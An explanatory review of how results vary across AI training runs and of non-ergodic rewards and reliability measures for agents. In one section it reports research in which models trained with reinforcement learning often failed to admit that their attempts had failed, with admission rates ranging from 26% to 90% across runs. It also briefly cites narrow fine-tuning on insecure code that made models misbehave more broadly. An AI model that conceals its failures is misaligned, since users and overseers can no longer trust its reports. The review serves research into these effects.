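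D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained a larger BERT five times from scratch and fine-tuned each pre-trained model 20 times on MNLI. The 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the ordinary test. The rank correlation between that score and accuracy on HANS was 0.07, so choosing the model with the highest ordinary score would hardly have improved accuracy on HANS. The ordinary scores were so close that their ranking was mostly noise, and their correlation with scores on a second ordinary test, which used other genres of text, was only 0.11.

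McCoy and colleagues suggest using models that favour grammatical rules from the start, or training data that cover more kinds of sentence. *UNMASK* (2026) instead looks for shortcuts in the training data and trains the model not to rely on them. This raised BERT's mean accuracy on the word-overlap sentences from 9.5% to 54.3%, while the ordinary score stayed at about 84%. But accuracy on the word-overlap sentences varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points over three seeds, compared with 0.3 points on the ordinary test.

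### A mean that describes no run

Suppose a run scores 100% if it learns the right rule, which happens with probability $p$, and 0% otherwise. The mean over runs is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. For $p = 1/2$, the mean is 50% and every run is 50 points away from it. After 1,000 runs, the standard error of the mean is only 1.6 points, but the next run is still equally likely to score 0% or 100%. If someone trains only three models, all three will get the same score a quarter of the time.

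Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found scores that cluster in this way. In one experiment they trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. The correct question for "the bird that can sing does fly" is "does the bird that can sing fly?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front would produce "can the bird that sing does fly?" Both rules fitted the training questions, but on the test questions the correct rule scored 100% and the other 0%.

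Zhao and colleagues trained 80 models with different seeds for each setting. When 90% of the other training sentences favoured the correct rule, the scores of the three-layer models formed a single cluster around 70%. Most of the six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. If 70% of the six-layer models had learned the correct rule and the rest had scored 0%, the two sizes would have had the same mean score. Each three-layer model would still have been inconsistent from one test sentence to the next, whereas each six-layer model would have been consistent, with the rule it learned varying unpredictably between runs.

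In another experiment, models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. Across 200 random seeds at each model size, the most common score jumped as models grew, but the share of runs that scored above 20% rose gradually. Researchers who train only one model at each size may therefore see an ability appear suddenly when the probability of learning it has risen gradually.

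Training a large language model 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When 10% of the mixture was exam questions, the 80 runs split into two groups. Runs in one group scored near 0% because they never learned to answer in the required format, and runs in the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The loss on the exam questions also split into two groups, and because loss changes smoothly, all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the split. The distribution of loss on ordinary text had a single smooth peak.

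This experiment is weaker evidence about knowledge than about format, because the successful group had mostly learned to give a valid answer. Resetting two layers also only approximates training from scratch.

### Behaviour that the reward leaves open

Work on larger models has found wide variation in behaviour that the training objective does not score. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model admits that its attempt failed. The main task was to combine four numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target number. The models first learned to report failures, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions.

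Across 20 runs of a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, the share of problems solved ranged from 34% to 49%, while the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The share of admitted failures also varied widely across 19 runs with 7 billion weights and eight runs with 32 billion, although the share of problems solved varied more at 32 billion too.

Training runs with the same seed can also produce models that behave differently. Feng and colleagues kept the seed fixed and changed only how the computer divided each batch of examples, which alters the rounding of the arithmetic. Across six such variants, the share of failures acknowledged in the model's output ranged from 19% to 85%.

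Their most direct test of underspecification used a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question." When the training examples contained it but nothing in the prompt determined when to use it, its frequency after reinforcement learning ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. They then added a rule that the phrase should appear in response to one marker in the prompt and not another. After the full training, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly.

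Feng and colleagues also reduced the variation without rewarding the behaviour, by penalising the model for drifting from its starting point on failed answers. In the smaller model, the standard deviation of the admission rate fell from 19 to 9 points, but the model solved somewhat fewer problems. In the 7-billion-weight model, it fell from 28 to 9 points, and the share of problems solved rose by 7 points. Smaller experiments with two other model families, Gemma and Phi, did not show the same large spread in the first place.

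### Whether size, data or averaging makes runs agree

Several results support the view that the problem fades as models and data grow. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights scored at or above guessing in every run on the same mixture that split the smaller model's runs into two groups. The smaller model did the same once exam questions made up more than 20% of the data. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of the PolyPythias models. Late in training, the larger models became more similar across seeds, while the smallest hardly did.

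Some recent training runs also agree closely. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports three near-identical reinforcement-learning runs of an agent with 8 billion weights. Their average scores were within 1.6 points of one another on familiar tasks and within 2.0 on unfamiliar ones. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes five fine-tuning runs on different samples of generated documents. The differences in behaviour between runs were small compared with the effects under study, which were typically 30 to 60 points.

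But models that agree on common cases can still disagree on rare ones. Fehlauer and colleagues found that models' predictions for infrequent words differed more at the end of training than at the start. In the same collection, van der Wal and colleagues found that agreement on multiple-choice answers between two runs with different seeds was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The collection's two outlier runs were both at the largest model size.

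Larger models are not always more stable. In Jordan's experiments, BERT-Large varied far more between runs than BERT-Base. D'Amour and colleagues compared 50 image classifiers of a standard size with 30 copies of a larger one pretrained on 300 million images. The standard deviation of accuracy fell from 2.4 to 0.8 points on pixelated pictures but rose from 0.8 to 1.9 on low-contrast ones. Larger models may also learn unwanted rules more easily. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, to see whether they would misbehave in unrelated areas. Only two misbehaved consistently across seeds, and larger models were more susceptible.

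More data of the same kind makes retrained models agree more, but only up to a point. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) retrained a model ten times at each of several training-set sizes. The measured distance between the retrained models' predictions fell from 0.83 with 200 examples to 0.62 with 800, then rose to 0.69 with 968. The marker experiment by Feng and colleagues suggests that including examples that determine which rule a model learns matters more than the number of examples.

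Averaging the predictions of many runs, as bagging does over subsamples, makes the result more reproducible and may also improve the loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that averaging models that differ only in initial weights, or only in data order, gives most of the benefit of an ensemble. But the average can follow the wrong rule. The 100 BERT copies had a mean accuracy of 19% on swapped sentences. A majority vote is correct only when at least half the copies are, so its accuracy can be at most twice the mean, or 38%, while the best single copy reached 66%.

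### How many runs reveal a rare outcome

If an outcome occurs with probability $p$ in each independent run, the probability that it occurs in none of $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires at least $\ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$ runs.

| Share of runs with the outcome | Chance of seeing it in 3 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 5 |
| 20% | 49% | 14 |
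| 10% | 27% | 29 |
| 5% | 14% | 59 |
| 1% | 3% | 299 |

If an outcome occurs in 10% of runs, three runs will miss it 73% of the time. If three runs show no failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. After 29 runs without a failure, that limit falls to about 10%. Even 29 runs are usually only enough to show that the outcome exists. If exactly one of them shows it, the 95% interval for its frequency is 0.1% to 18%.

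The runs also have to be independent in whatever determines the outcome. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pre-trained a small transformer with 278 different seeds on text about the positions of cities. They then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between cities in the same region of the world and tested it on angles between cities in different regions. The pre-training losses were all within a 5% band, but accuracy on this test ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 of the 278 models exceeded 30%. At that rate, a researcher would need about 54 pre-training runs for a 95% chance of getting at least one such model.

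Repeating the fine-tuning would not have replaced those pre-training runs. Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the models with 14 seeds each, and only models near the borderline changed category. For the others, 14 fine-tunings gave the same category as one. Low pre-training loss didn't identify the good models either, since the tenth of models with the lowest loss included only two of the 15 good ones. McCoy and colleagues started all their copies from one pre-trained BERT, and suspected that repeating the pre-training would have increased the variation further.

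Accuracy on familiar regions predicted accuracy on mixed regions better when Yang and Park penalised changes to the model's internal representation during fine-tuning. Without the penalty, the median model reached 89% on familiar regions, whether or not it could handle mixed ones. With the penalty, accuracy on familiar regions ranged from 10% to 86%, and its correlation with accuracy on mixed regions rose from 0.51 to 0.67. The penalty kept models from making up for a poor representation by reshaping it to fit the training examples.

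*Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) also recommends many seeds, because a few runs can miss anomalies, and suggests a first check that takes less compute. In its experiments, instability appeared early in training, so comparing a few seeds early on could be enough to judge a setting. But runs that agree early can still diverge. Feng and colleagues restored one model from halfway through reinforcement learning and continued it ten times with different random choices. By the end, the share of failures the model admitted ranged from 11% to 88% across the ten runs.

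A developer who has already chosen one model can find out which rule it learned without 29 runs. Testing it on 100 swapped sentences would measure its accuracy on them with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, enough to distinguish 0% from 66%. But someone has to think of testing swapped sentences first, and the result would hold only until the model is retrained.

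## Agents whose gains and losses compound

A developer who has chosen one model and checked which rule it learned may then run it for months. If each result determines how much is at stake in the next, the average over separate trials can be misleading even though the model never changes. Ole Peters of the London Mathematical Laboratory illustrates this with a coin gamble in which the player stakes all their wealth in every round. Heads multiplies that wealth by 1.5, and tails by 0.6.

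Averaged over many players, one round multiplies wealth by

$$\frac{1.5 + 0.6}{2} = 1.05.$$

The tosses are independent, so the ensemble average after $T$ rounds is $1.05^T$ times the starting wealth, a growth of 5% a round.

One player who sees $H$ heads in $T$ rounds ends with $1.5^H \times 0.6^{T-H}$ times the starting wealth. The share of heads settles at one half, so the growth factor per round approaches

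$$\left(1.5^H \times 0.6^{T-H}\right)^{1/T} \to \sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} = \sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949.$$

In the long run almost every player loses about 5% a round, because a gain of 50% and a loss of 40%, in either order, leave a player with 90% of their earlier wealth.

With a starting wealth of 100, the mean after 100 rounds is about 13,150 and the median is 0.52. About 14% of players end with more than they started with. More than half of the expected wealth comes from players who get at least 71 heads, about one player in 60,000. A test with a few hundred players would almost certainly include none of them and have a far lower mean.

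### Training on expected reward

In reinforcement learning, developers usually train an agent to maximise the expected sum of its rewards. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, apply this objective to a version of the gamble in which the agent stakes a fraction $\alpha$ of its wealth each round. Expected wealth grows by a factor of $1 + 0.05\alpha$ a round, so the objective favours staking everything. The long-run growth of a single agent, in logarithms, is

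$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big[(1 + 0.5\alpha)(1 - 0.4\alpha)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(1 + 0.1\alpha - 0.2\alpha^2\right).$$

The long-run growth rate of wealth is largest at $\alpha = 0.25$, where it is about 0.6% a round, and it is negative for any stake above one half. Investors call the rule that picks 0.25 the Kelly criterion.

Some of the same researchers had earlier tried this with PPO, a widely used training algorithm. In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023), Baumann, Noorani and colleagues trained agents on three kinds of reward and ran each trained agent 100 times for 1,000 rounds, with each run starting from 100.

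| Reward during training | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in the logarithm of wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in a transformation learned from data | 17,517 | 956,884 |

The agent trained on plain wealth did worst even on the mean, which it was supposed to maximise. Over a million runs, its mean rose to about 48,010 because a few runs ended with very high wealth. The other two agents did far better but were not optimal, since a constant stake of 0.25 gives a median of about 50,000. Results varied between training runs, and agents sometimes learned to stake nothing.

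The average can mislead in a different way when a single failure ends all future earnings. In the 2026 paper, a delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps, but on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip and the safe route 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route makes only 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, for a total of about 8,900 points. A robot that always takes the safe route passes that total on trip 112.

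For the robot, the expected total over the whole deployment gives the right answer, since it is higher for the safe route on any plan of 23 trips or more. The error comes from averaging over trips that all begin with an intact robot, so longer test episodes would correct the score. In the coin gamble, staking everything maximises the expected total over any number of rounds, so the gambler needs a different objective.

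### Ergodic rewards and ergodic Markov chains

Reinforcement-learning researchers usually apply the word "ergodic" to a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. The chain is ergodic if it can get from any state to any other and does not run in a fixed cycle. Baumann and colleagues (2026) instead apply the word to rewards. They call a reward process ergodic, in the exact sense, if its time average equals the expected reward at every step.

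They prove that an ergodic chain has ergodic rewards if the chain has finitely many states, it starts from its long-run distribution, and the reward depends only on the states it moves between. If the chain starts elsewhere, the two averages agree only for late steps, which they call asymptotic ergodicity. Rewards can also be ergodic when the chain is not, as when an agent never leaves its first state and collects one point per step.

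Baumann and colleagues (2023) also give an example of an ergodic chain with non-ergodic rewards, but it seems to be mistaken. The chain jumps at random between a state with a reward of +1 and a state with a reward of −1. They argue that the rewards are not ergodic because the running total is unbounded. But the average reward per step converges to zero, which is also the expected reward, as the 2026 theorem implies.

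The coin gamble falls outside the theorem because the reward depends on wealth already won. Counting wealth as part of the state doesn't help, because wealth never settles into a long-run distribution. Ergodicity can also fail because the environment changes or has disconnected parts. For example, a robot sent to either a small town or a big city for its whole life faces only that place's level of danger, so a policy tuned to the average of the two places may suit neither. This is much like a single sequence that comes from only one ergodic component.

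The rewards of a robot that takes the direct route are not ergodic in the strict sense, because its expected reward falls from 89 points on the first trip to almost nothing on much later ones. They are asymptotically ergodic, however, because every such robot is eventually destroyed and earns zero from then on, and the average reward over robots also tends to zero. A policy's rewards can therefore be asymptotically ergodic even when the policy is unsafe.

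### Changing what the agent maximises

An ergodicity transformation is a function $h$ of the accumulated reward whose steps have the same distribution at every point of a run. For the coin gamble it is the logarithm. When the player stakes everything, each toss adds 0.405 to the logarithm of wealth or subtracts 0.511, however rich the player is. These steps are i.i.d., so their time average and ensemble average are both −0.053. An algorithm that maximises the expected step therefore also maximises long-run growth.

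If nobody knows how the rewards arise, the transformation has to come from data. Baumann and colleagues (2023) record a run, estimate how the variance $v(u)$ of the next change depends on the current total $u$, and set

$$h(x) = \int^x \frac{du}{\sqrt{v(u)}}.$$

In the gamble the typical change is proportional to wealth, so $\sqrt{v(u)}$ is proportional to $u$ and the integral gives the logarithm again.

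They also tested the method on two standard control tasks, with five runs each, and changed the equipment between training and testing. When the pole being balanced on a cart was made twice as long, the transformation helped slightly. When one link of a robot arm was made 50% longer, the ordinary algorithm ended close to the minimum reward, while the transformed version still reached its targets. Rewards in these tasks don't compound as they do in the gamble, so the results are better evidence for the method's robustness than for the argument about time averages. The method needs a complete run before it can update the agent, and it ignores the agent's current state.

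Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, avoid the transformation by adding long-run growth to the objective directly:

$$\max_\pi\; (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}^\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right] + \lambda\, G^\pi.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, $G^\pi$ is the growth rate along one run, and $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1. When a total is multiplied by a random factor at each step, the geometric mean of those factors estimates $G^\pi$, as $\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6}$ does for the coin. Ordinary rewards can be negative, so Sheng and Baumann instead add up the rewards in a window of $N$ steps, take the $N$-th root of the sum's absolute value, and give the result the sum's sign.

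In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, every nonzero $\lambda$ tested with $N = 2$ beat the ordinary algorithm over 100 episodes. In the pole-balancing task with $N = 5$, most values did. The median and mean total reward rose in both tasks. The reason is less clear. With $N = 2$, a window worth 100 points counts as 10 and a window worth 4 counts as 2, so the substitute mainly compresses large rewards, which could help training whether or not anything compounds. On the coin gamble, the 2026 paper reports that the method learned a winning stake with $\lambda = 1$.

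The third remedy in the 2026 survey leaves the reward alone and makes the agent face the same choice many times within one training episode. Suppose the agent can keep its wealth or take the gamble, and tails has probability $p$. The gamble has positive expected value until $p$ reaches 56%, but its long-run growth rate turns negative at 44%. Agents trained on single rounds switched to the safe option near the first point, and those trained on long sequences switched near the second. The survey suggests this is because very rich runs become too rare in long sequences to affect training. Researchers have so far tried all three remedies only in simple environments, and nobody has a good measure of how non-ergodic the usual benchmarks are.

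### Scoring an agent that cannot recover

The robot's problem arises whenever a failure ends a deployment. Suppose an agent succeeds on 99% of independent tasks. Its chance of completing 500 in a row is

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066,$$

or about 0.7%. Half of all such deployments fail by task 69. If someone can undo each failure, the agent completes about 495 of the 500 tasks and the 99% describes it well. If not, a 90% chance of getting through all 500 requires a failure rate of about 1 in 4,700, and it would take some 14,200 tests without a single failure to establish that rate with 95% confidence.

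Some evaluators now report how often an agent succeeds on all $k$ attempts at the same task. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) traces the measure to τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents, on which GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt and succeeded on all eight attempts for 25%. The paper also notes that the well-known estimates of AI "time horizons", the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, do not analyse how results vary between runs.

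In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 office tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, and ran each task 20 times. An attempt counted as a success only if the database ended in the right state with no unwanted changes.

| Model | Mean success | Success on all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% |
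| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% |

Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89.35% of the tasks but could do few of them reliably. The ranking of the models also depends on the measure. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on mean success but second on repeated success.

These figures do not give the chance that a long deployment runs without a failure. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that success on all $k$ attempts equals the single-attempt rate to the power $k$ only if the attempts are independent. If all tasks were equally hard, Claude Opus 5's mean would imply a $0.665^{20}$, or 0.03%, chance of succeeding on all 20 attempts at a task. The actual rate is much higher because the model completes nearly half the tasks every time and fails mostly on the others. A company that needs one of those dependable tasks can rely on the model for it. But if the agent gets 20 tasks drawn at random from the whole set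 and must complete them all, its chance is about 0.03%.

Estimating success over repeated attempts also requires each attempt to start fresh. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) estimates the probability of success on all $k$ attempts from $n$ trials with $c$ successes as $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of all groups of $k$ trials that contain no failure. With 19 successes in 20 trials, the estimate for five in a row is 75%. The formula assumes that earlier attempts don't affect later ones, so Li and colleagues reset the database for each trial. A deployed agent's database isn't reset, so a refund sent to the wrong customer is still on record when the next customer writes.

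Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task of two benchmarks. Their overall reliability score combines consistency between runs, robustness to small changes and how well an agent predicts its own failures. Newer models scored moderately better on τ-bench and hardly better on GAIA, a test of general assistants, although accuracy rose much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The overall score excludes safety violations, because an average would hide the risk from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

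A few benchmarks run one long episode in which money carries over. In *KellyBench* (2026), agents bet on a whole season of English football. The best model lost 8% on average over five runs, and many models went broke in some of their runs. *Business Arena* (2026) ranks 15 models by mean final net worth over ten runs, but also reports the spread and the number of runs that kept the starting capital of $80,000. *AhaBench* (2026), which has agents run a simulated vending business, reports survival separately from profit.

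A mean balance does not show how many runs went bankrupt. *CEO-Bench* (2026) reports that in the vending test Vending-Bench 2, Claude Fable 5's average balance over five year-long runs grew from $500 to about $5,700. The mean would be the same if four runs had gone bankrupt and the fifth had ended with $28,500.

### The dispute over ergodicity economics

Peters has built a wider theory on the coin gamble. In *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019) and later work, he argues that economists wrongly judge choices by averaging over outcomes that the person choosing will never experience. He says people should instead maximise the growth of their wealth over time, which for compounding wealth means maximising its expected logarithm. He uses this to explain insurance, which can raise the long-run growth of both the buyer's and the seller's wealth even though it cannot raise the expected wealth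 of both.

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory never assumed ergodicity. The theory assigns a utility $U(x)$ to each amount of money and picks the option with the highest expected utility, $\sum_j p_j U(x_j)$. It covers a single choice by a single person, with no averaging over time or parallel worlds. Farmer, in *The Peters Paradox*, adds that economists commonly use the logarithm as the utility function. Someone with that utility turns down the all-in gamble, because each round lowers the expected logarithm of their wealth by 0.053. Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, call Peters's theory traditional growth optimisation with a new metaphysical justification.

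Peters and his supporters reply that the logarithm follows from how wealth changes, not from a person's taste for risk. The same person should therefore behave differently when gains multiply than when they add up. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), in their *Reply* to Ford and Kay, say that laboratory experiments support this. Doctor and colleagues had already criticised one such experiment because only 10 of its 312 rounds counted towards the payment, the payment was capped at about $560, and the multiplying gambles were harder to assess, which could itself make people cautious. Ford and Kay maintain in *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* that their criticism still stands.

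Baumann and colleagues (2023) apply the argument to machines, which have no psychology to explain a taste for risk. However, a developer can give an agent a logarithmic objective without believing that it has tastes. In the coin gamble, both theories then lead to the same training objective.

Evaluators don't have to decide why the logarithm is right, because both sides agree that expected wealth is a poor guide for the single player. Ford points out that if only the end result matters, any finite series of compounding gambles is equivalent to one large gamble over the final outcomes. Under either theory, an evaluator needs the distribution of final outcomes at the length of the real deployment, which a mean over separate episodes doesn't provide.

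The number of rounds matters a great deal, as an example from Doctor and colleagues shows. A player with $10,000 must choose between two processes for three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round. Process B multiplies it by 10, except that with probability 1 in 10,000 it divides it by $10^{200{,}000}$. Process A has the higher average growth rate, but B ends at ten million dollars more than 99.9% of the time, and practically everyone would choose it. Over millions of rounds, the large loss in B would occur about once every 10,000 rounds and wipe out far more than the gains since the last one.
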